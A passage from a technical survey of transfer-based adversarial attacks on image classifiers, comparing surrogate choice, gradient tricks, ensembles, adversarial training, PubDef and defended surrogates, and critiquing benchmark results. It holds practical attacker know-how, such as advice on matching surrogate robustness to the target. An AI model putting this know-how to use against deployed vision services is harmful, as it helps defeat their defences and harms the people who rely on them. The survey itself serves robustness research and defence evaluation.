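| Surrogate | Residual blocks | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
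| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6% | 44.8% |

Among ResNets with the same type of block, the rate with SGM rises with the number of blocks. But the rates for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 differ by almost 7 percentage points, although both have sixteen blocks, and ResNet-101 has a lower rate than ResNet-34 despite having twice as many blocks. Without SGM, depth makes little difference. Examples built on DenseNet-201 transfer much better, at 36.0% without SGM and 65.5% with it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DenseNet-201 having about thirty times as many skip connections as ResNet-152, but DenseNets differ from ResNets in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the connections.

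Against VGG19, however, the success rates of ordinary attacks fell considerably as the surrogate grew from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. In the figures above, plain I-FGSM reached 52.5% with the ResNet-18 surrogate, while PGD, a very similar attack, reached 45.0% with the ResNet-152. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because a shallow surrogate is more like a shallow target.

A more recent comparison suggests that the best depth also depends on the attack. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, built examples on a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-101 and tested both sets on ten other models. The ResNet-18 was the better surrogate for seven of the ten with their own attack, FRO, but the ResNet-101 was better for seven with OPS, the attack that leads the 2026 benchmark. For example, FRO's success rate on Inception v3 fell from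 96.3% with the ResNet-18 to 90.2% with the ResNet-101, while OPS's rate on a vision transformer rose from 58.3% to 72.9%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would do better to test examples from several surrogates on models they own than to pick the deepest surrogate.

### Other changes to the backward pass

SGM favours short paths over long ones, and many networks have paths of different lengths even without residual blocks. A transformer block has two parts with a skip connection around each, an attention layer A and a small network M, so Wang, Mo and colleagues use (1 + γM′)(1 + γA′). An Inception v3 block has no skip connections but adds up four parallel branches, with one, one, two and three convolutions. They multiply by γ for each convolution:

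γP₁′ + γP₂′ + γ²P₃′ + γ³P₄′

For examples built on a ResNet-50, SGM with γ = 0.6 raised PGD's success rate from 43.5% to 56.8% against VGG19, from 28.1% to 41.4% against Inception v3, and from 14.7% to 18.9% against the transformer ViT-B. It also improved many attacks that already used other methods of improving transfer.

Two results in this study look like errors. The success rate from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 rises from 54.5% to 99.98% when SGM is added to plain PGD, which is higher than the rate for any of the stronger attacks with SGM. In the ViT-B results, one attack with SGM has the same ten success rates as a different attack with a different add-on. Neither affects the three comparisons above.

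Linear backpropagation (LinBP) changes the ReLUs instead of the branches' weights. Take a block whose branch multiplies by a matrix W₁, applies a ReLU and multiplies by W₂. The ordinary derivative of the block is 1 + W₁DW₂, where D zeroes the gradient wherever the ReLU's output was zero. LinBP leaves D out and uses

1 + αW₁W₂

where α rescales the branch to allow for the missing ReLU. The backward pass then treats the branch as linear, although the forward pass still applies the ReLU.

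In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, LinBP and SGM have almost the same average success rate, 46.6% and 46.5%, but do well on different targets. LinBP fooled VGG-16 with 87.7% of images and SGM with 73.2%, while on PiT, a transformer, the rates were 22.7% for LinBP and 33.5% for SGM. A later attack, BPA, replaces the on-off derivative of the ReLU with that of a smooth function and treats max-pooling layers similarly. It averages 66.5%, so the way gradients pass through nonlinear layers evidently affects transfer a good deal.

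### Overfitting the surrogate

Most other remedies assume that an attack can overfit its surrogate. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training images that do not help with new ones. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe transfer as a similar problem with the roles of model and image swapped. The attacker adjusts an image instead of a model, the surrogate serves as the training data, and the unknown target models serve as the test data.

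I-FGSM is more effective than FGSM against the surrogate, but its examples transfer less often. Mi (2026) argues in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* that this happens because repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate's local gradients. If that is right, the attacker should look for a perturbation that works for reasons that also apply to other models, even if it raises the surrogate's own loss less.

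### Momentum

One widely used remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and moves the image by the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Dividing by this sum gives every step's gradient equal weight, whatever its size. The constant μ sets how long past gradients keep their influence, and attackers often set it to 1. Suppose the scaled gradient for one colour value is 3, then 2, then −1. I-FGSM moves the value up twice and then down. With μ = 1 the running total is 3, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM moves the value up all three times, despite a negative third gradient that may be a quirk of the surrogate at that point.

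Momentum raised the benchmark average from 27.7% to 38.3%. Some of this gain may come from larger perturbations rather than less overfitting. With momentum, colour values reverse direction less often, which makes them more likely to reach the perturbation limit. MI-FGSM therefore probably changes the image more than I-FGSM does under the same limit.

### Averaging over altered copies

An attacker can also alter the image before computing the gradient, for example by resizing or rotating it. Many attacks do this for N copies at each step and average the results:

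ḡ = (1/N) × Σ ∇ₓL(Tᵢ(x), y)

where T₁ to T_N are random transformations. Backpropagation runs through each transformation, so ḡ still says how to change the original image.

Averaging might help by bringing the gradient closer to a direction that other networks share. As a simple model, suppose each copy's gradient is the sum of this shared part and a copy-specific part ten times as long, which points in an unrelated direction for each copy. The cosine between a single gradient and the shared part is 0.1. Averaging N copies shrinks the copy-specific part by a factor of √N and leaves the shared part intact, so the cosine rises to 0.42 with 21 copies and 0.71 with 101. Real copies all pass through the same weights, however, and averaging cannot remove a part that they have in common but other networks lack.

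The first attack of this kind, DIM, randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size, and its success rate averages 49.6% in the benchmark. Later attacks alter the image more, such as by warping it or transforming separate blocks in different ways. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, averages 76.4%. A related attack, TIM, blurs the gradient to approximate averaging it over shifted copies of the image. TIM averages 38.8%, hardly better than momentum, but its effect depends on the target. It raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure, which purifies images before classifying them, and lowered it from 22.5% to 16.5% on PiT.

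Copies that look different to people may still produce nearly the same gradient. Liu, Ye and colleagues argue that a transformation helps when a network's first layers respond to it differently, and when those differences also appear in other architectures. They measured how much the relations between 21 altered copies of an image differed between the first layers of a ResNet-18 and those of a ViT. FRO had the smallest difference of six attacks, as intended. But the measure does not rank the other attacks well. It ranks SIA above OPS, although OPS fooled the ViT on 58.3% of images and SIA on 47.0%.

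### Flat regions of the loss

Another group of attacks looks for images whose neighbours also have a high loss. Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) states the goal as

maximise over x′ the minimum over n of L(x′ + n, y), with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

For each candidate adversarial image x′ within the usual budget, RAP's inner search finds the small change n that does most to restore the right label. RAP then chooses the x′ with the highest remaining loss. Suppose the loss is 5 at one candidate image but falls to 0.5 nearby, and is 3 at another but never falls below 2.5 nearby. RAP would select the second image, although I-FGSM would select the first for its higher loss. The second is more likely to fool the target model if that model's loss has roughly the same peaks as the surrogate's in slightly different places.

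RAP averages 53.6% in the benchmark, and its inner search takes extra computation. Later attacks approximate the same goal with less computation or search the neighbourhood more thoroughly. The best of them, MEF, averages 77.5%, the highest score among attacks that change only how the gradient is used. On the ViT, MEF reaches 68.4%, compared with 14.5% for momentum alone.

### Several surrogates

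To remove quirks that belong to one set of weights, an attacker can use several models. Liu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016, in the study whose targeted examples from a single surrogate almost never transferred. For an untargeted attack on K surrogates, averaging their probabilities for the true label gives the loss

L = −ln((p_y⁽¹⁾ + p_y⁽²⁾ + … + p_y⁽ᴷ⁾) / K)

Later attacks average the logits or the separate losses instead. The choice affects how much each surrogate influences the attack. Suppose two surrogates with only two classes assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 to the true label. With averaged probabilities, a small change in the first surrogate's logits raises the combined loss about nine times as much as the same change in the second's. With averaged losses, the change in the second's logits raises it about ten times as much, even though the image already fools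 that surrogate.

Liu and colleagues report that untargeted examples built on several models transferred better than those from any other method they tried. For the first time, a large proportion of targeted examples also transferred with the chosen label. Some fooled Clarifai's online classifier, which used a different set of labels.

In untargeted attacks by Wu and colleagues, 26.6% of the images built with plain PGD on a ResNet-152 fooled Inception v3, compared with 24.4% of those built on a ResNet-34 and 36.0% of those built on a DenseNet-201. Building them on all three models together raised the rate to 66.0%, and adding SGM and random resizing raised it to 93.1%.

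The benchmark's simplest ensemble attack weights the ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks equally and uses momentum. It averages 52.2% on the nine models and defences outside the ensemble, compared with 27.7% for momentum on the ResNet-50 alone. Over all thirteen models and defences, it averages 66.8%, while four attacks that combine surrogates in more sophisticated ways average 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. These results give little support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that the four attacks do better.

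An attacker with few models can create more from them. Ghost Networks applies random dropout inside a network and randomly rescales its skip connections to create many slightly different networks without training. It averages only 43.9%, probably because the variants are too alike. MBA fine-tunes once to estimate a range of plausible weights, then samples surrogates from that range. Over the same nine models and defences, it averages 63.0%, about 11 points more than the simple ensemble.

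### Retraining the surrogate

The attacker can also change the surrogate's weights before starting. The most successful attack of this kind in the benchmark, Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA), fine-tunes the surrogate to lower

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓ ln p(y|x) − ∇ₓ ln p_data(x|y)‖

The first term keeps the classifier accurate, and λ sets the weight of the second. In the second term, p(y|x) is the surrogate's probability for the true label, and p_data(x|y) measures how common images like x are among real images of class y. Nobody knows p_data exactly, but its gradient can be estimated. After fine-tuning, the direction that most reduces the surrogate's confidence in "cat" should also make the image least like real cat photographs. Other classifiers trained on cat photographs should also be sensitive to changes in that direction.

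DRA averages 86.4%. Model Alignment, which fine-tunes the surrogate to agree more closely with a second model's predictions, averages 66.1%. Retraining the surrogate does not always help much, since one trained with MTA averages 47.0%, about the same as SGM on the unmodified ResNet-50. Adversarial training also changes the surrogate, and its effects depend strongly on the target.

### Success rates and computing cost

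The next table compares attacks from each group in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The published averages include the surrogate itself, so the third column excludes it, and the fourth averages the four transformers. Every attack listed below MI-FGSM, except RAP and MEF, uses MI-FGSM as its base by default. The 46.5% for SGM therefore comes from SGM and momentum together.

| Attack | Published average | Without surrogates | Four transformers |
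|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 38.3% | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| SGM | 46.5% | 42.1% | 33.9% |
| LinBP | 46.6% | 42.1% | 30.7% |
| DIM (random resizing) | 49.6% | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| RAP (flat regions) | 53.6% | 49.8% | 43.1% |
| Simple ensemble of four | 66.8% | 52.2% | 54.4% |
| L2T (learned transformations) | 76.4% | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| MEF (flat regions) | 77.5% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
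| DRA (retrained surrogate) | 86.4% | 85.8% | 82.0% |
| OPS (random transformations) | 91.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% |

Examples built on a ResNet-50 can now fool transformers. I-FGSM fooled the ViT with 7.5% of its images, DRA with 75.3% and OPS with 90.6%. Basic attacks such as I-FGSM have low success rates because they barely exploit the weaknesses that ResNets and transformers share.

The attacks also differ greatly in how much computation they need. With ten steps, I-FGSM, momentum, SGM, LinBP and DIM each compute ten gradients per image, an ensemble of four models computes forty, and attacks that average over N copies compute about 10N. DRA needs a round of fine-tuning first, but the attacker can then reuse the surrogate for any number of images.

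Liu, Ye and colleagues timed six attacks of that last kind on one consumer graphics card. With 21 copies per step, the attacks took between 0.4 and 8.2 seconds per image. With 101 copies, FRO took 1.9 seconds, OPS 9.5 and the slowest attack almost 40. Much of the difference arises because some programs process the copies together and others process them one after another. Even the longest time would hardly deter someone who needs a single adversarial image. But an experimenter can make one attack look better than another by giving it more copies.

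### How far OPS's lead holds up

OPS may owe part of its lead to such a difference. At each of T steps, it computes the gradient at the current image. It then adds Nₑ random perturbations in turn, applies Nₚ random transformations to each result, and averages all the gradients before a momentum update. The transformations are ordinary ones, such as rescaling the colour values or resizing and padding the image, used alone or in combination. The total number of gradients is

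T × (Nₚ × Nₑ + 1)

This is 210 with ten steps, four perturbations and five transformations of each perturbation. It rises to 9,010 with ten steps, thirty perturbations and thirty transformations of each, the largest setting that Guo and colleagues plot.

The stated justification for OPS is that any accurate target model lies close to the surrogate in the space of all possible classifiers, so the attacker should sample the surrogate's neighbours. But the distance between two models here is only the difference in their average loss. Two models with the same average loss are at distance zero even if they make entirely different mistakes, so closeness in this sense gives no reason to expect transfer. The case for OPS therefore depends on its results.

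In the paper that introduced OPS, at most 76.3% of the images that OPS built on a ResNet-18 fooled a ViT. Liu, Ye and colleagues, who were not involved in that paper, also tested OPS, though they were promoting a rival attack. They ran OPS unmodified from the software library that the benchmark uses, and gave every attack 21 copies per step. The table compares success rates on the ViT for OPS and two other attacks that use altered copies.

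| Test | Surrogate | OPS | DeCoWA | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 benchmark | ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 59.8% | 50.0% |
| Liu, Ye and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 72.9% | 62.1% | 51.9% |
| Liu, Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 58.3% | 53.7% | 47.0% |

With the ResNet-101, DeCoWA and SIA score within about 2 points of their benchmark results, but OPS scores almost 18 points lower. The gap for OPS is even larger against DiffPure. OPS fooled DiffPure with 88.9% of images in the benchmark and 31.6% in the outside test, which used an Inception v3 surrogate. SIA's rates were 27.8% and 28.6%.

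A likely explanation is that OPS used many more copies in the benchmark, since it benefits from extra copies more than its competitors do. Built on a ResNet-18 with ten copies per step, OPS, DeCoWA and SIA each fooled PiT with about 52% of images. With 101 copies, OPS reached 77.1% and DeCoWA 70.0%. Wang and colleagues leave each attack's settings to their software and do not list the number of gradients beside the success rates, so readers cannot check this explanation from the benchmark alone.

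OPS is still a strong attack when every attack uses the same number of copies. With examples built on the ResNet-101, OPS reached 72.9% on the ViT, the highest of the six attacks and slightly ahead of FRO's 71.6%. With examples built on the ResNet-18, FRO led by 11 points. Neither result supports a lead as large as in the benchmark, where OPS beats the next-best attack based on altered copies by 15 points on average and by 27 on the ViT.

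## Adversarially trained ResNets as targets and as surrogates

The attacks in the 2026 benchmark barely affected the one adversarially trained model it included. Adversarial training defends a network by training it on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. This also changes which perturbations the network responds to, so it behaves differently from a normally trained network when an attacker uses it as a surrogate.

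### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the defender should instead lower the loss under the worst perturbation of each image. Awad and colleagues write this objective as

minimise over θ the average of (maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A white-box attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Suppose one setting of the weights gives a cat photograph a loss of 0.1 without a perturbation and 5 under the worst one, while another setting gives 0.5 and 1.2. Ordinary training would lead to the first setting, but adversarial training would lead to the second because its worst-case loss is lower, even though the network is less confident about the unchanged photograph.

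In practice the trainer approximates the inner maximum with PGD. For each batch of training images, the trainer

1. runs PGD against the current weights to perturb every image within the budget,
2. computes the loss on the perturbed images with their true labels,
3. adjusts the weights to lower that loss, and
4. moves to the next batch and attacks the changed weights.

The last step keeps the perturbations up to date. A network trained only on perturbations computed for its first version could learn to resist those but stay vulnerable to others.

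With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes ten forward and backward passes for the perturbation and one for the weights, or about eleven times the computation of ordinary training. Awad and colleagues used free adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation. One backward pass supplies both the image gradient and the weight gradient, so the trainer updates the perturbation and the weights together. The trainer repeats this several times on the same batch, carrying the perturbation over from one repeat to the next.

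Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unchanged images, or clean accuracy. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) report clean accuracy on ImageNet of 80.4% for an undefended model and 63.0% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they found. Some of that gap may come from the training recipe, since Wightman and colleagues found differences of about five points between ordinary recipes. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 96.3% without a defence and 85.3% for an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10.

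### Robust accuracy on RobustBench

Djilani and colleagues took nine defended ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table lists six, with their accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. The clean accuracies are estimates and could be off by a few points. Each is the robust accuracy divided by the share of images on which AutoAttack failed. For the ResNet-50, the estimate is close to the 63.0% that Sitawarin and colleagues report.

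| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy (estimate) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 51% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 62% | 35.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 67% | 38.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 78% | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 79% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 80% | 59.6% |

Swin-L, a transformer, led this version of the leaderboard. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, comes within about a point of it, so convolution itself does not explain the ResNets' low scores. The larger models also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation, while the three ResNets had plain adversarial training from 2020. Better training can also help a wide ResNet. The two Wide ResNet-50s in the earlier comparison of PGD with AutoAttack kept 40.0% and 42.4%. AutoAttack still finds an adversarial example for about a quarter of the images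 that the best models label correctly.

### The same models under black-box attacks

Djilani and colleagues ran black-box attacks on these models at the same budget. The next table gives the share of images whose label each attack changed. MI-FGSM and LGV are transfer attacks. LGV keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting series of weights. TREMBA is a hybrid that uses surrogates to learn a compact description of perturbations, then searches it by querying the target. All the surrogates were undefended.

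| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 50.5% | 43.8% | 42.9% | 26.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| LGV | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | 20.6% | 16.1% | 15.1% | 8.7% |

LGV changed the label of 90.1% of images on an undefended ResNet-50, but plain adversarial training stops nearly all of its examples. Square Attack does much better than the transfer attacks because it queries the target model. Even at a budget of 16/255, only Square Attack, TREMBA and SignFlip (a query attack that uses labels) succeeded on more than 20% of images against plain adversarial training.

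These results support the claim that models hardened against white-box attacks also resist black-box attacks, but only as a general tendency. AutoAttack succeeds less often against larger ResNets, but MI-FGSM's success rate does not fall with model size. Among the best models, resistance to black-box attacks no longer improves with robustness to AutoAttack.

One exception is an ensemble that mixes a defended network with an ordinary one. It ranked second under AutoAttack, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its undefended half shares weaknesses with the undefended surrogates. A defender who expects transfer attacks should therefore test against them directly.

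### PubDef

A defender who expects attackers to build adversarial examples on public models can train against those examples alone. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for attackers who can use any public model and any known attack but cannot train a network or run a query attack.

The defender first chooses a few public models that had different kinds of training: ordinary, adversarial under an L-infinity budget, adversarial under an L2 budget, and training against common image corruptions. For ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues left out the L2 group because such models are scarce. The defender builds PGD examples x₁, x₂, … on these models and trains a new network to lower

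L(x, y) + π₁L(x₁, y) + π₂L(x₂, y) + …

where each π is the weight given to one attack. One network can learn to resist several surrogates at once. In a small CIFAR-10-style game with four surrogates, a defender who trained four networks, one per surrogate, and picked among them at random could guarantee only 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained on all four attacks scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against each.

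In the main test, the researchers combined 24 public models with 11 attacks and reported accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations.

| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef kept 70.6% accuracy on the attacks used in its training, so it lost less than eight percentage points on attacks it had never seen. It also trains faster, because the defender can build all the examples in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the training data take about half as long as with adversarial training.

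The comparison with adversarial training is probably too favourable, however. Under attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified about 43% of the images it had originally labelled correctly, and the undefended model misclassified all of those it had labelled correctly. The 43% is close to the success rate of white-box AutoAttack against the ResNet-50 in Djilani and colleagues' test, and far above their transfer rates. One would expect both results if the public models included the two baselines or near copies of them. A company that used those public weights would face this danger, but one that ran adversarial training privately would probably do better than 36.2%.

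White-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0% because PubDef trains on fixed examples that depend only on the public models. Adversarial training instead recomputes the worst perturbation whenever the weights change. Suppose just two perturbations, a and b, could fool a network, and every public model is vulnerable to a. PubDef learns to resist a but is never trained against b, so a white-box attacker who follows the network's own gradient will find b.

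Query attacks exploit the same gap. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of Square Attack cut PubDef's accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%, while an adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to each query raised accuracy under attack to 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for the adversarially trained model. But an otherwise undefended model reached 66.2% with the same noise, so the noise accounts for much of this robustness. It also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy to 88.9%.

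### Slightly robust surrogates

An attacker can also download a defended model and use it as the surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tried this with ResNet-50s adversarially trained under L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They generated 1,000 targeted examples on each, within an L-infinity budget of 16/255, using 300 steps with momentum, random image changes and a blurred gradient. The table shows how often other networks predicted the target label.

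| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at L2 0.1 | Trained at L2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 (a later variant) | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (learned from captioned images) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of an 8-bit step, so "slightly robust" is meant literally. A budget of about 0.1 worked best against convolutional targets, and one nearer to 1 worked best against transformers. Attack success fell at budgets above these.

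To find out why, Springer and colleagues perturbed one photograph until its representation in the surrogate's last layer before the logits matched that of a second photograph. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two images' representations in the target's last layer. With VGG-16 as the target, the average was 0.33 for the ordinary surrogate, 0.53 for the one trained at 0.1, and 0.33 again for the one trained at 5. They interpret this to mean that slight robustness makes a network rely on features that many other networks share, while strong robustness keeps it from using fragile features that undefended targets still use.

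The trend was different for defended targets. Examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 hardly transferred to models adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, and transfer success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

### "Defense That Attacks"

Awad and colleagues tested the effect on more architectures, with untargeted attacks. They built examples at 16/255 on small versions of four designs, none of them a ResNet, using the MIG attack, which combines momentum with gradients averaged between a black image and the photograph. The targets were eight larger networks, including a ResNet-152. They used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each network. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

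| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The defended ResNet-152 labelled 61.1% of the unchanged images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 47.8% on adversarial examples from an ordinary DenseNet-121 and to 8.0% on those from the adversarially trained DenseNet-121.

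Defended surrogates had a smaller advantage against ordinary targets, and an ordinary surrogate closely related to the target could do better. Attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for attacks made on a defended DenseNet-121. Awad and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of defended surrogates to their reliance on meaningful parts of an object. They illustrate this explanation with a few pictures, but these aren't enough to establish it. In a picture of an ostrich, the pixels that most influenced a defended network lay on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary network relied more on feather texture and background.

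They conclude that widespread adversarial training could make a population of models easier to attack. Their models limit how widely that conclusion applies. They trained at a budget of 2/255 but attacked at 16/255. Their defended ResNet-50 kept only 13.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255, whereas the RobustBench ResNet-50 keeps 35.0% under the stronger AutoAttack.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

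Djilani and colleagues compared a defended Wide ResNet-101 surrogate with an ordinary one at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the average success rate across all attacks was 35 percentage points higher with an ordinary surrogate than with a defended one. Ghost Networks, for example, succeeded on 49.4% of images with the ordinary surrogate and 18.0% with the defended one. Against defended targets, using a defended surrogate raised the average success rate by about 6 points. Ghost Networks' success rate against the defended Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%.

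Djilani and colleagues therefore advise attackers to match the surrogate's robustness to the target's. The gradients of defended targets aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of undefended ones, even across different architectures, which supports this advice.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) reached the same result in a larger study, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on ImageNet at 4/255. For each dataset, they used ordinary surrogates and the least robust, median and most robust defended models they had collected. The table shows the increase in the targets' error in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks.

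| Targets | Ordinary surrogates | Least robust | Median | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Even with the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV raised the error of undefended targets by 89.5 points, while no other attack raised it by more than 27. Fenaux and colleagues think that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate erases the surrogate's robustness, and Djilani and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own results.

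Matching the surrogate to the target helps the attacker, but defended models still resist attacks better than undefended ones. Averaged over the nine attacks, with the best of the four surrogate types in each case, defended ImageNet models kept 67.3% accuracy and undefended ones 42.6%. On CIFAR-10, defended models kept 78.7% and undefended ones 22.6%.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates work better among defended models. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of these ten as a surrogate to attack the other defended models. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation has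 to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Whether the studies conflict

| Study | Attack | Defended surrogates | Effect on undefended targets | Effect on defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | targeted, 16/255, ImageNet | ResNet-50s, L2 budgets up to 5 | better when slightly robust | better, and rising with robustness |
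| Awad and colleagues | untargeted, 16/255, ImageNet | four designs, L-infinity 2/255 | better on average | much better |
| Djilani and colleagues | untargeted, 4/255, ImageNet | mainly one strongly defended wide ResNet | much worse | better |
| Fenaux and colleagues | untargeted, 8/255 and 4/255, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | weakest to strongest of a large collection | much worse | better |

In all four papers, attacks made on a defended surrogate transfer better to a defended target than attacks made on an ordinary one. The results differ for undefended targets, and differences in attack budget probably explain much of that. A robust network changes its prediction only when a perturbation alters features that resist small changes. A budget of 4/255 is rarely enough to alter them, so the image often fools neither the surrogate nor the target. A budget of 16/255 is enough, and because undefended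 networks also use those features, the image can fool them too.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the perturbation budget affects how well examples from defended surrogates transfer. At 4/255, PGD examples from a defended ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. At 16/255, PGD examples from a defended Swin-B fooled four undefended networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% on three networks for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. The two defended surrogates have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. Testing the same surrogates at both budgets would settle whether the budget explains the difference.

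The two studies also define "robust" differently. Springer and colleagues vary the L2 training budget of a single architecture, starting from no defence. Fenaux and colleagues vary architecture, training data and method together, and measure robustness by accuracy under AutoAttack. Differences between architectures could hide the rising trend that Springer and colleagues found, so the weak correlations that Fenaux and colleagues report are compatible with it. Good evidence supports matching surrogate and target by whether they are defended, but there is little evidence that an attacker gains by also matching their AutoAttack scores.

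### Shared weaknesses among defended models

If defended surrogates work best against defended targets, the defences must share some weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this on four adversarially trained classifiers at 4/255, using 500 images that all the models labelled correctly before the attack. The table gives the success rate of plain ten-step PGD, with the surrogate on the left.

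| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

Adversarial images made on each of the three other defended models fooled the defended ResNet-50 about 7% of the time. Images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it only 0.4% of the time (two images out of 500), so shared robustness evidently mattered more than shared architecture. Elaborate transfer methods added almost nothing. Between different defended models, OPS, which led the 2026 benchmark, had an average success rate of 5.9%, compared with 5.8% for PGD.

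Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped where the models are sensitive by marking the gradient at each colour value of an image as positive, negative or too small to matter. These maps were similar across defended classifiers, but their similarity was near zero across undefended ones. Sitawarin and colleagues similarly found that, on CIFAR-10, perturbations from different adversarially trained models had average cosine similarities of 0.23 to 0.24, higher than for ordinary models.

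The subtitle of the shared-vulnerabilities study, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for adversarially trained classifiers, since an average attack success rate of 5.8% leaves most images safe. The study's headline success rate of 80.4% is for purifiers placed in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. In that test, the surrogate and target systems used the same ResNet-50 with different purifiers, so the attacker had the target classifier's exact weights. The attacks on adversarially trained classifiers did not have this large advantage.

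## Whether keeping a model secret protects it

White-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet succeed almost every time, so a company has an obvious reason to keep its weights, training data and defences to itself. The argument that secrecy will not protect the model has four premises:

1. The attacker can get a good surrogate.
2. Adversarial examples built on the surrogate fool the target model often enough to be useful.
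3. The attacker can act without knowing beforehand which examples will work.
4. The perturbation survives whatever the service does to an image before classifying it, such as resizing or compressing it.

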